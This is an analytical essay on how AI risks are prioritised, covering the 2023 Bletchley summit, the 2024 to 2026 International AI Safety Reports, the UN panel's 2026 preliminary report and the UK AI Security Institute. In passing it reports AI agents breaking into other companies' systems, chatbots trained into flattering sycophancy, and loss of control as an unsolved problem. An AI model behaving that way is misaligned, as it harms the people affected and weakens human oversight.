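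The dispute over licences also shows how the funders' beliefs and the companies' interests might coincide. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that a licensing system would entrench the few companies able to cope with it. Open Philanthropy's spokesman said that rules for the most powerful models would burden rich companies but not their smaller rivals. Either could be right, depending on where the threshold is. SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, which few start-ups could afford, whereas a licence for every general-purpose model would suit the largest companies. But the companies disagreed about licences. Sam Altman of OpenAI called for them, while Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said they looked like "picking winners".

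Money is only part of what holds such a network together. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe AI safety as an *epistemic community*, a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They identify four practices that sustain it: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions. One of the forums accepts contributions only from people its moderators consider experts, and serves some of the purposes of a journal. Ahmed told a meeting at Stanford that forecasts of rapid progress also help recruit researchers, especially when AI advances faster than expected, according to *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024).

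A student can therefore learn the argument about extinction, find a job and publish research while rarely meeting anyone who rejects the argument. This is a good reason to want outside reviewers, but most specialised fields are insular to some degree, and the study was not designed to test whether the community's claims are true. Ahmed herself thought AI ethics researchers could learn from how well the safety field organises itself.

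In DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres examine the ideas behind the effort to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Several of these movements advocate using technology to take humanity beyond its present limits. Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind these movements descend from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, the attempt to "improve" the human population by controlling who had children.

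The TESCREAL bundle has a serious weakness as an explanation of the official ranking. Prospect, which is sympathetic to the critique, reports that the bundle includes both people who fear AI will destroy humanity and accelerationists such as the investor Marc Andreessen, who has adopted the label. Andreessen's firm opposed SB 1047. Beliefs shared by the bill's supporters and opponents cannot explain why anyone puts catastrophe first, though they might explain why both sides take superhuman AI so seriously. Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, doubts that the label is informative at all. An idea's origins are also poor evidence about its truth, since even chemistry developed partly from alchemy.

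People inside and outside AI companies have sometimes issued warnings together. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, which had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy, organised a letter warning of a "risk of extinction from AI". Politico reported that some key figures at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed it. So did Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who work for none of them. The companies could still have gained from the letter, but the range of signatories makes it unlikely that the warning was simply the industry's message.

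### Who was in the room

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 46 academic and civil society bodies and 40 industry bodies as guests at Bletchley. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) counted 34 technology companies among the 40 and found that half of the 40 were headquartered in the United States.

The list of organisations invited to the summit includes critics such as the AI Now Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League, the Ada Lovelace Institute, Mozilla and the Center for Democracy & Technology. It has roughly as many organisations known for work on rights and bias as for work on extreme risks, such as the Future of Life Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI. But an invitation did not guarantee a place in every meeting. Kak said hers was one of "woefully few civil society voices" in the room with government leaders and executives on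 the second day.

No trade union appears on the list, which supports the complaint by the TUC, whose 48 member unions have 5.5 million members, that working people had no seat at the table. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* defends the summit on the grounds that a wide range of expert views was present. That is true, but hearing from experts on biased software is not the same as hearing from people who have lost their benefits because of it.

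The UK government had consulted more widely before the summit. Its summary describes 24 events at which people raised deepfakes, bias, lost jobs and the danger of regulatory capture. Participants broadly agreed that the frontier risks on the summit's agenda mattered too. However, officials had already published the summit's objectives when they invited these views, so the public had little chance to change its subject.

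Officials had made an important decision even earlier, in spring 2023, when they designed Britain's taskforce on foundation models. Inviting a union in October could not have changed that design. In *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in Science that July, the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House's science office under President Biden, noted that Britain had just put £100 million into the taskforce. They added that AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from current systems. They argued for a *sociotechnical* approach, which studies an AI system together with the people and institutions around it, and thought it necessary for future dangers as well as present ones.

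Some technical AI safety research also supports the case for wider participation. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell studied what happens when a system pursues only some of the things a person cares about. Suppose a video site's program is built to increase viewing time and advertising income, with no regard for the user's sleep. It will reduce the user's sleep whenever doing so increases viewing time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that, under certain assumptions, a system like this eventually makes the person arbitrarily badly off.

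Valenzuela and Harding report that Hadfield-Menell then reinterpreted the result. If each of the things that matter belongs to a different person, the same proof shows that a system that leaves somebody out ends up taking from her to serve the others, as well as denying her the benefits.

The proof assumes that the things people care about are independent. Where their interests overlap, as they do in preventing a pandemic, those who are included may protect those who are not. The proof is only an analogy for what happens at a summit, because ministers do not optimise as single-mindedly as a program. Still, it suggests that people's absence matters most when a harm falls only on them.

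Two experiments tested whether consulting the public changes the rules written for chatbots. In one, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a model. Their rules differed significantly from Anthropic's. A model trained on the public's rules performed as well as one trained on Anthropic's and was slightly less biased. In the other, researchers at Google DeepMind held discussions with women and members of three ethnic minorities, and the resulting rules also differed from developers' rules.

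Companies ran both projects, and researchers wrote up the rules in the second. Audience members at Stanford also worried that keeping only rules with broad support would favour majority opinion. So participation can change what developers write down, but the measured effect on the model was small. Neither project asked people which dangers a government should tackle first.

Some critics want fewer companies at these meetings. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), a commentary on the summit, agrees that American technology firms helped turn the agenda towards catastrophe but considers their involvement a benefit, because rules are unlikely to work without their cooperation. That is a stronger argument for consulting companies about how to carry out rules than for letting them help choose what the rules are about.

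### What a motive can tell us

People with a stake in a ranking may still be right about it, but their stake affects how much others should rely on their word. A mechanic who earns money by replacing brakes might call good ones worn, so a driver learns less from the warning.

How much a warning should raise someone's estimate of a danger depends on how much likelier the warning is if the danger is real than if it is not. In an invented example, someone starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that a danger is real. A company executive would warn of it 90% of the time if it were real and 60% of the time if it were not, since warnings also bring publicity, so hearing the executive should raise the estimate only to about 14%. An outside scientist would warn of it 60% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it were not, so hearing her should raise the estimate to 40%. Neither warning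 makes the danger less likely, so exposing the executive's motive cannot prove that the danger is false.

Many of those who warn of catastrophe don't profit from selling chatbots, though they may care about grants and reputations. Yoshua Bengio works at a university and a nonprofit, and Stuart Russell is a professor at Berkeley. The network of funders still matters. If ten researchers learned an argument on the same forum and depend on the same foundation, their agreement is weaker evidence than that of ten people who reached the same conclusion separately.

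The critics' possible conflicts of interest deserve the same scrutiny. Foundations pay for much of their work, and some have employers with an interest in the outcome. Mitchell works for Hugging Face, which hosts open models and could lose business if governments restricted them. Her employer's interest is a reason to check her arguments but doesn't justify dismissing them.

People depend less on experts' word when outsiders can examine the evidence. Another laboratory can repeat a hacking test, and Hugging Face knew firsthand that OpenAI's agents had broken in. Nobody can check a forecast of extinction this way, so people must rely much more on the judgement of those they trust. The charge of undue influence therefore mainly weakens the parts of an official assessment that depend on expert judgement, and barely affects the parts that report recorded attacks.

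### Who wrote the 2026 report

The International AI Safety Report depends heavily on expert judgement, and its contributors are a more varied group than the critics of Bletchley might expect. Sayash Kapoor, who regards AI as a normal technology, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who developed the idea of accumulative risk, both helped write the 2026 edition. Other writers come from organisations that focus on extreme risks, such as Apollo Research and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. The 24 senior advisers include Arvind Narayanan and Alondra Nelson as well as Russell and Geoffrey Hinton. The civil society reviewers, about 30 in all, included the Ada Lovelace Institute, Mozilla and Algorithm Audit, a Dutch nonprofit that looks for bias in software, but again no trade union. The 18 industry reviewers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

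Bengio and colleagues say that the writing team had full discretion over the content and used reviewers' comments "where appropriate". An adviser could object to a chapter, or to the lack of one, but neither advisers nor companies could insist on a change.

*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) had chapters on bias, privacy, the environment and copyright, and its advisers included Narayanan, Nelson and the Ada Lovelace Institute. All three were still advisers on the next year's edition, which dropped those chapters. Having prominent critics as advisers was evidently not enough to keep the subjects in.

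The writers changed more. The 2025 team included Deborah Raji; Chinasa Okolo of the Brookings Institution, who had complained that the Bletchley summit ignored data labellers; and Emma Strubell, known for research on AI's energy use. None of them is among the 2026 writers. The report's narrower focus may have led to their absence, rather than resulted from it. Once Bengio and his colleagues had decided to concentrate on emerging risks, they had less need for specialists in bias or energy.

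Government representation on the expert panel also changed. The United States had a nominee from its Department of Commerce in 2025, but the 2026 edition does not name it among the countries represented. The panel gives only technical feedback, so the change probably affected the report's standing in Washington more than the report's content.

The list of contributors is therefore good evidence against the charge that one network wrote the report alone, but readers can't tell much from it about who won the arguments. The UN's climate panel publishes its reviewers' comments and the authors' replies. If the AI report did the same, readers could see whether Narayanan or the Ada Lovelace Institute had asked for a chapter on bias, and how the writers replied.

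## How international scientific reports tried to cover both

Scientists who advise governments on AI have tried two ways of covering both present harms and catastrophe. Until 2025, the International AI Safety Report covered both. The 2026 edition had a narrower scope and left AI's broader social effects largely to a new scientific panel at the United Nations. A single report lets ministers compare biased software with engineered viruses by the same standard of evidence, but it becomes long and slow to write. Two reports can each go into more depth, as long as together they cover every subject.

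### One report for everything

The interim edition, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), came out in May 2024. Its 75 contributors had about six months to write it. They covered only general-purpose AI but included a wide range of risks, with sections on bias, privacy, the environment and copyright as well as cyberattacks, dangerous uses of science such as biological weapons, and loss of control.

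The contributors sorted the risks partly by certainty. In their conclusion, they wrote that deepfakes, scams and biased outputs were already doing harm. Mass unemployment, AI-enabled terrorism and loss of control might follow, but experts did not agree on how likely these were. This is close to the critics' view of the evidence. The contributors also spent about three pages on ways to make AI fairer, and asked whether general-purpose systems could be made fair at all.

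Bengio and his secretariat sought consensus among 32 expert advisers, nominated by 30 countries, the European Union and the UN, and offered to print any disagreement that remained. Only Ireland's nominee, Ciarán Seoighe, took up the offer. He thought the tone "excessively negative" and feared that policymakers would conclude the outlook was bleak whatever they did. He also wanted later editions to assess what generative AI was doing to information, education and democracy, and to explain how human rights assessments could reduce risks before anyone deployed a system. He called the lack of such assessments a significant omission.

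Seoighe's point about rights resembles Amnesty International's objection to the Bletchley Declaration, but he wanted a longer report and did not ask for less on weapons or loss of control. The other 31 advisers did not add printed notes. They may have been satisfied, or they may only have thought a note was not worth the trouble.

The full edition of January 2025 was much longer. It said more about the environment and unequal access to AI around the world, as Bengio had said he wanted in a note to the interim edition. The environment had the longest section on any risk, at 11 pages, one more than loss of control. Bias had eight pages, one more than cyberattacks. However, the report still had no section on human rights assessments, and its contents page no longer listed a separate section on fairness methods, though some of that material may have moved elsewhere.

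The International AI Safety Report came closest to covering everything in one place, but it was long. It discussed 13 risks over 87 pages, and its references began on page 230. It also dated quickly. Writing ended on 5 December 2024, and before publication OpenAI released test results for its o3 model, including one that Yoshua Bengio, the report's chair, and many other experts had until recently thought out of reach. Bengio had to add a note at the front. This is a good reason to update the capabilities chapter often, but not to drop bias from the report, since a new maths score hardly changes what anyone knows about unfair hiring.

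### What the writers dropped, and why

Bengio and colleagues limited the February 2026 edition to emerging risks, which they define as "risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities". In a footnote, they give bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as examples of what they left out. They also dropped the sections on market concentration and the gap in AI research between countries, without mentioning either in the footnote. Bengio writes in his foreword that the change followed "extensive consultation", but he doesn't name anyone who took part or describe what they wanted.

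One stated reason is what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. Governments may entrench useless rules if they act too early, or leave people exposed if they wait for proof. The dilemma is worst where scientists know least, so Bengio and colleagues focused on those areas. This is a good argument for studying loss of control but a weaker one for dropping bias, because nobody knows how many people biased software turns away each year, yet they kept AI-generated media, for which they describe the evidence as robust.

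The word "frontier" explains the selection better. Newer models make more convincing fakes, so deepfakes qualify regardless of how good the evidence is, while the crude Dutch benefits model does not. But the rule is hard to apply consistently. The most capable models need the largest data centres, so their electricity and water use also arises at the frontier. Leaving it out makes sense only if the test is what AI can do, rather than what it takes to build it. An agent that interviews job applicants is also as much a frontier product as one that writes scam emails, so the rule should cover both.

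Bengio and colleagues also appeal to the Bletchley Declaration, which emphasised safety risks at the frontier of AI, but they acknowledge that the same governments recognised broader concerns such as human rights and fairness. The January 2025 edition had covered those concerns under the same mandate, so the mandate allowed the narrower scope but did not require it.

Finally, Bengio and colleagues wanted to complement other assessments, including that of the UN's scientific panel. This is sensible in principle, because two teams summarising the same studies would waste effort. But the timing was awkward, because the UN appointed the panel's members only in February 2026, the month the narrower edition appeared, according to Desmarais (2026), in *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm*. Governments had promised such a panel in 2024, so Bengio and colleagues could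 expect it, but they could not have known how much it would write about bias.

### What stayed in

Even after the narrowing, five of the eight risks in the 2026 edition lie outside the catastrophe domains: crime and deepfakes, manipulation, unreliable systems, effects on jobs, and effects on human autonomy. The section on autonomy includes people trusting an AI system's answer without checking it, and the use of companion apps. These apps have tens of millions of users, a small share of whom show signs of growing loneliness.

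The report held claims on these subjects to the same standard of evidence as claims about loss of control. On manipulation, it describes an experiment in which people's beliefs about trivia questions shifted by 17 percentage points after a conversation with an AI system, compared with 9 points after a conversation with a person. In a much larger study, of almost 77,000 people, AI moved opinions on policy by 12 points. But the report notes that people outside the laboratory have more to lose by changing their minds, and that only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media is classified as AI-generated. It concludes that manipulation with AI is real but not yet widespread.

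They report that warning labels raised the share of deepfake videos that people recognised as AI-generated from 10.7% to 21.6%, so people still missed most of them. They also point out that labels do nothing about some of the worst cases, since an AI-generated image of child abuse does harm even if everyone knows it is synthetic.

### What the page counts show

The table compares section lengths in the three editions, based on their contents pages. Each section is counted from its first page to the first page of the next. The table leaves out general sections, such as the one on open models in the January 2025 edition, and treats cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control as the catastrophe domains.

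| Edition | Pages on risks | Pages on catastrophe domains | Share | Pages on bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 22 | 6 | 27% | 2 |
| January 2025 | 87 | 26 | 30% | 8 |
| February 2026 | 51 | 22 | 43% | 0 |

The share of pages on catastrophe rose by almost half between the last two editions because everything else was cut more. Pages on catastrophe fell from 26 to 22, while other pages fell from 61 to 29. The size of the increase depends on how one classifies cyberattacks, which are already happening. Without them, the share rose from 22% to 29%.

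Page counts are reasonable evidence of where writers put their effort, but poor evidence of which danger they think is worst. The environment ranked first by page count in January 2025, which would be hard to explain if length reflected the writers' view of severity. A section may be long because the subject is disputed or because it contains large charts, and a long section may be reassuring. The longest risk section in the 2026 edition, on loss of control, includes the finding that current systems cannot yet escape human control. The executive summary, which is all that many officials will read, gives each of the eight risks one short paragraph.

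The loss of the whole section on discrimination is more revealing than a change in length. For each risk with its own section, the 2026 edition describes gaps in the evidence and challenges for policymakers. An official responsible for equality law will find no such account of discrimination, and therefore no list of the research that governments should fund. The report might mention bias under another heading, where she could easily miss it.

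### The United Nations report

The other half of the division arrived on 1 July 2026, when the UN published the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*. The panel has 40 members from every region of the world. Its co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize and has documented how social media platforms spread disinformation. Their findings cover seven domains:

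1. the science of AI and where it is heading
2. uses in science, health, education and agriculture
3. the economy
4. security, systems and the environment
5. human rights, information and democracy
6. culture, individual wellbeing, autonomy and child safety
7. management, governance and reliability

The panel promised a "balanced" analysis, which it defined as "a commitment to evaluating empirical data without undue bias towards optimism or pessimism". This definition covers the balance between AI's benefits and its risks, but not the balance between one risk and another, which is what the present-harms critics dispute. A report could meet it while discussing only engineered viruses or only biased software. The members also wrote that they had concentrated on some of the most pressing opportunities and risks, but they did not explain how they chose them.

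In practice, coverage of the two agendas was fairly even. The executive summary's account of risks begins with AI-generated images of child abuse, sexual deepfakes and deaths linked to chatbots that flatter their users, then turns to catastrophic outcomes in the next paragraph. The chapters on security and on human rights are three pages each.

The security chapter is strongest on cyberattacks. The panel reports that Anthropic's Mythos model found several flaws within weeks of testing, including one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another had been in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, for 16 years, in code that automated tools had already run five million times. Firefox's developers, who used advanced models to look for weaknesses, fixed 423 security bugs in the browser in April 2026, compared with 20 or 30 a month in 2025.

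The FFmpeg case provides a small part of the comparison with existing tools that Heidy Khlaaf had asked for, but it covers a single flaw, and the panel gives no rate of false alarms. Much of this evidence comes from Anthropic itself. It also shows what models can do for defenders. The panel reasonably infers from this what they could do for attackers, but the evidence does not document actual harm.

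The chapter covers the other catastrophe domains in less depth. The panel calls keeping agents controllable an unsolved problem, and it cites the International AI Safety Report in defining the risk, which makes the two reports even less independent of each other. The chapter mentions biological weapons once, in passing. Later the panel lists them among the subjects on which it cannot draw confident conclusions, because studies suggest that AI is lowering the expertise needed but nobody knows by how much. The General Assembly had also barred the panel from military matters, so it could not cover part of this subject or the targeting systems that worry the AI Now Institute.

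The human rights chapter is mostly about information. It has good experimental evidence on persuasion, such as a finding that extra training can make a model up to 51% more persuasive. It also has a careful page on elections, which covers the 82 deepfakes of public figures that researchers found in 38 countries in the year to July 2024. The panel discusses the presidential election that Romania's constitutional court annulled because of digital interference, and notes that people still dispute the role of the platforms' algorithms.

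The panel carelessly writes that 99% of deepfake videos target women and girls, which is hard to reconcile with the deepfakes of politicians it discusses on the next page. In another chapter, it makes a similar but much more plausible claim about deepfake pornography alone.

The panel devotes only a few general sentences to discrimination. It writes that biased AI can lead to discrimination, which is illegal in most countries and often affects women, children and racial minorities. It cites research on hiring software but gives no figures and describes no cases. Elsewhere it lists bias, alongside deception and loss of control, as a way AI can depart from human values. It gives far more information about how AI can influence voters than about how it can deny people jobs.

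### Did the second report fill the gap?

The six subjects that lost their sections in the International AI Safety Report fared very differently at the UN.

| Subject | Pages in January 2025 | Treatment by the UN panel in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | 11 | One key point and a note on missing data |
| Bias | 8 | A few general sentences |
| Market concentration | 5 | A section of its own, with figures |
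| Privacy | 5 | Short passages, mostly on surveillance |
| Copyright | 5 | Passing mentions |
| Gap in AI research between countries | 4 | Two sections |

The panel is strongest on inequality between countries. It reports that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China 15%. It also documents that AI works badly in most languages, a present harm the critics seldom mention. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned smallpox into syphilis, and a sentence about intravenous antibiotics into one about intravenous insecticides.

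The panel also provides most of what Seoighe asked for in 2024. It covers information, education and democracy, and recommends human rights impact assessments as an established way to find and reduce risks. It supports this recommendation with an analysis of more than 700 decisions by European data protection authorities.

The UN report fills part of the gap but not the part about discrimination, perhaps because of how the panel divided up AI. The report focuses on general-purpose systems and presents systems built for one task mainly as useful tools that detect eye disease in India, warn farmers of drought, and are easier to govern. The Dutch tax authority's model was too specialised for the International AI Safety Report and would be out of place among the UN's positive examples, so neither group of scientists had much reason to examine a system like it.

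Dividing the field between two reports has also produced a good deal of duplication, since both cover cyberattacks, loss of control, deepfakes, persuasion and jobs. Some of this is inevitable, because neither group could leave out the subjects governments ask about most. But the division saved less effort than its supporters might have hoped, and a subject that had eight pages in January 2025 now has no section in either report. Omissions were easier to see under the older method, which had a single contents page.

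This would not be hard to fix. Bengio and at least two advisers to the 2026 safety report, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, sit on the UN panel, so all three are well placed to check what both reports leave out. The panel drafted its text in about three months and called it preliminary. Its next annual report is due in time for a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027. The panel's list of possible topics for shorter briefs includes the environment and child safety but not discrimination, although a brief on legal and judicial systems might cover it. The first brief, published in September, was about loss of control.

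### Headlines

Some press coverage led with catastrophe. Abdulla (2026), for example, was headlined *UN panel warns no guarantee AI stays under human control*. The new body was already a "safety panel" in Desmarais's February headline, although its mandate includes benefits and social effects.

Other journalists chose a different focus. Moon's (2026) Engadget story, *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up*, was about governments falling behind. The Next Web (2026) focused on the dominance of the United States and China and on the evidence dilemma. UN News (2026) covered the launch and quoted the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, on displaced workers and growing inequality. Gill said these realities were now "independently verified", which is too strong because the panel had summarised other people's studies. In a story about online abuse of women, UN News cited the panel's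 figure that 88% of leading AI researchers are men.

These few articles show that journalists could find either agenda in the report, but not which message reached most people. The co-chairs had supplied both agendas. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) carried side-by-side statements in which Bengio warned that science could not rule out catastrophic harm and Ressa said that the forces driving AI forward were not those that would deliver its benefits. The United Nations (2026) opened its press release with the warning that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities, which would naturally lead a reporter in a hurry to write about losing control.

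### What the critics said

A week after the UN Scientific Panel on AI published its preliminary report, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel had emphasized frontier AI and catastrophe and covered the harms of existing systems in much less depth. They noted that this emphasis matched the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members.

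This is only half right as a description of the whole report. It fits discrimination, but not deepfakes, child safety or the concentration of power, and biological weapons got thinner treatment than any of those. The complaint about method is much stronger. The panel did not explain how it selected and ranked its topics, so readers cannot tell whether discrimination got a few sentences because the members thought it less serious, because they found the evidence poor, or because none of them offered to write about it. Tucker and colleagues also point out that the panel relies heavily on evidence from AI companies and people close to them, despite warning that these companies design most of the safety tests for their own products.

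They also wanted fuller information about money. The panel's donors are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but it had not published the amounts, the conditions or its members' own interests. The critics disclosed that Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and that the website that published the article has also received Omidyar money. In September, the journalist Nafeez Ahmed reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (2026) that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Such ties are a good reason to publish a declaration of interests for every member, although they do not show that anyone altered the text, and the panel was frank about the power of a few companies.

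Another objection is that the panel described harm without saying who causes it. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, traced this to the panel's definition of AI. In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as one that pursues "human-defined objectives". The UN panel instead referred to machines that "perceive, learn and act", and mentioned neither objectives nor the people who set them. This allowed the panel to write that chatbots "have developed sycophancy" without mentioning that companies trained them to please their users.

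Salvaggio found one passage that blames decisions about design and deployment, but thought the rest of the report undermined it. The panel makes a similar point at least once more, writing that AI persuasion is "engineered, not inevitable". The wording still matters, because an official who reads that a chatbot developed a bad habit may ask for more research, while one who reads that a company trained it to keep people talking may ask for a law. The same is true of agents that break into other companies' systems, so the objection to the wording does not depend on which danger gets priority.

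The Manushya Foundation, a human rights organisation, went further and called the report a disappointment. It accepted the evidence but objected that the panel had documented concentrated wealth and harm to vulnerable users without naming ownership and profit as the cause. For example, the panel describes who captures the gains from AI as the core unresolved question but doesn't answer it. Governments had told the panel to be relevant to policy without prescribing any. This explains only some of the panel's caution, because identifying a cause is a scientific task, as climate scientists have shown.

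The panel's proposed remedies drew criticism too. It suggested that a global fund might help poorer countries obtain computing power and expertise. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* argues that if the largest technology firms supply the money, chips or models, the fund could deepen the dependence it was supposed to reduce. That would depend on who pays and on what terms, which nobody had settled.

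The panel's mandate is to document disagreement as well as consensus, yet it published only a general statement that no member need endorse every point. Tucker and colleagues asked it to print competing views with the reasons for each, which would take almost no extra work. Bengio had done this for the interim safety report in May 2024, when Seoighe's objections took up less than a page.

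## How governments divided the work between institutions and rules

Governments' rankings of AI risks have more direct effects than scientists' decisions to drop a subject from a report, which take away no one's legal rights. A government's ranking can determine which risks an institution is paid to study and what duties companies have to meet. Britain divided the risks of advanced AI between public bodies, the European Union gave them different legal weight, and the US standards agency listed them together without ranking them.

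### A British institute for every risk

Rishi Sunak's government launched the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 with a wide remit. In *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the government promised that the institute would explore all the risks, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the unlikely but extreme case of humanity losing control of AI completely.

In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology described four areas for the institute's early tests. One was misuse, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Another was societal impacts, including privacy, biased outputs and systemic discrimination. The institute would also test how well companies' safeguards worked and look for abilities that might lead to loss of control.

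The institute was set up to study only advanced AI, so a simple program like the Dutch benefits model was outside its remit. It was not a regulator and had no say over whether a company released a model.

DSIT also said that the institute would concentrate on research that others could not or did not do, and that only governments could run national security tests, because these need very sensitive knowledge. This is a good argument for specialising. A university can test a chatbot for bias with invented CVs, but it cannot ask a government weapons laboratory which of the chatbot's answers would really help an attacker.

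Three months later, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) found that the government had moved too far towards a "narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety". The committee called for a "rebalance", with a more positive vision of AI's opportunities and "a more deliberate focus on near-term risks".

Critics can claim only part of this as support. The Lords worried most that Britain would fall behind commercially. The near-term dangers they stressed most were cyberattacks, terrorism, child sexual abuse material and disinformation, although they also asked for better protection against discrimination. They called concern about existential risk exaggerated and said it must not distract policymakers, but they wanted compulsory safety tests for high-risk models because they could not rule out a catastrophe. They defined a catastrophe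 as more than 1,000 deaths in the UK and tens of billions in damage. They thought one unlikely within three years, and none has happened so far.

### From safety to security

A year after the Lords reported, a new Labour government narrowed the institute's remit. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

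Those risks included two present harms, fraud and AI-generated images of child abuse. Kyle listed fraud alongside chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and set up a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office on subjects such as the abuse images. The institute's focus therefore included present harms that were crimes, such as using a cloned voice to steal a pensioner's savings, but not those that were matters of fairness, such as a hiring program rejecting a woman because of her age.

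In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) argued that bias was being dealt with elsewhere. He wrote that his own department was addressing it through a programme called the Fairness Innovation Challenge and through work on *AI assurance*, which means checking that AI systems do what their makers say. He also kept loss of control in scope, citing the 2025 International AI Safety Report's warning that risks could come from the models themselves.

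Ministers said that little had changed. In *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) said the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". That is hard to reconcile with the 2023 plan, which listed systemic discrimination among the first things to test. But the plan doesn't show what work the team actually did. If the team had done little on bias, the critics mainly lost a commitment to future work rather than an existing programme.

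Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects people and society, told The Independent he was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias from the AI Security Institute's scope (*Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*). He said it was unclear whether the government still had any plan to deal with the harms it had promised to tackle. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that inaction could turn the public against AI.

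The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* criticised the UK institute's partnership with a Ministry of Defence laboratory as a sign that Britain was turning towards military uses of AI. It argued that the most advanced models have security flaws that endanger the countries using them. On that view, an institute devoted to security might still neglect an important security risk.

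### Whether other bodies can do the job

Kyle's defence depends on what the other bodies can do. The Fairness Innovation Challenge was small. According to DSIT's *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025), it gave just over £465,000 to four projects and ended in March 2025, the month after Kyle cited it.

It did produce useful research. In one project, a small firm, Coefficient Systems, gave language models nearly identical CVs under different names and asked them to rank the candidates, repeating the test 200 times for each job. The models showed racial and gender bias, but the direction depended on the job. One model favoured Black candidates and women for a human resources post, and Asian candidates and men for a software engineering post. An employer who tested such a model on a single job could easily draw the wrong conclusion about other jobs.

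DSIT says that all four projects found some bias, which slightly overstates the findings. The Alan Turing Institute's team found no significant difference in how a financial model treated statements from richer and poorer parts of the world. The model's main weakness was that large numbers or a strongly positive sentence could skew its output.

A grant programme cannot make employers change anything, so ministers rely on existing regulators for that. When asked whether the institute would get statutory powers, the junior minister Feryal Clark replied that most AI systems should be regulated "at the point of use", by the regulators who know each field (Clark, 2025, in *AI Security Institute*). Britain has at least 13 regulators with some responsibility for AI, according to Computer Weekly, but none devoted to it.

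Two UK regulators matter most for discrimination, and both have real powers. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, can fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In November 2024 it published audits of companies that make AI recruitment tools. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and others guessed an applicant's gender or ethnicity from a name. The office made almost 300 recommendations.

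The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) can investigate employers and support people who sue them, but it cannot impose fines. It helped fund the case of Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier who lost access to the Uber Eats app after its facial recognition checks failed to match his photographs. Uber settled with him in 2024. Such support is useful, but only to victims who know software was involved.

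The EHRC's larger problem is money. Its budget has been frozen at £17.1 million, Computer Weekly reported after the commission's chair gave evidence to Parliament's human rights committee in February 2026. The EHRC's *Strategic plan 2025 2028* says its budget has fallen since 2010 while its duties have grown. When ministers first asked regulators to apply a set of AI principles, the commission said it would need more resources and had received none, according to Local Government Lawyer.

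By comparison, the AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. That funding is almost four times the EHRC's whole budget, and the EHRC spends most of its budget on matters unrelated to AI. The institute spends as much in three days as the Fairness Innovation Challenge gave out in total. The research areas it lists as examples include cyber misuse, control and AI's influence on people's views, but not discrimination.

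The funding gap shows that the government gave other bodies responsibility for bias without planning to spend comparable sums on it. The gap is partly reasonable, because testing advanced models requires expensive engineers and computing power, while much equality work requires lawyers. It also doesn't show that ministers took the institute's money from the EHRC, whose budget began shrinking long before the institute existed.

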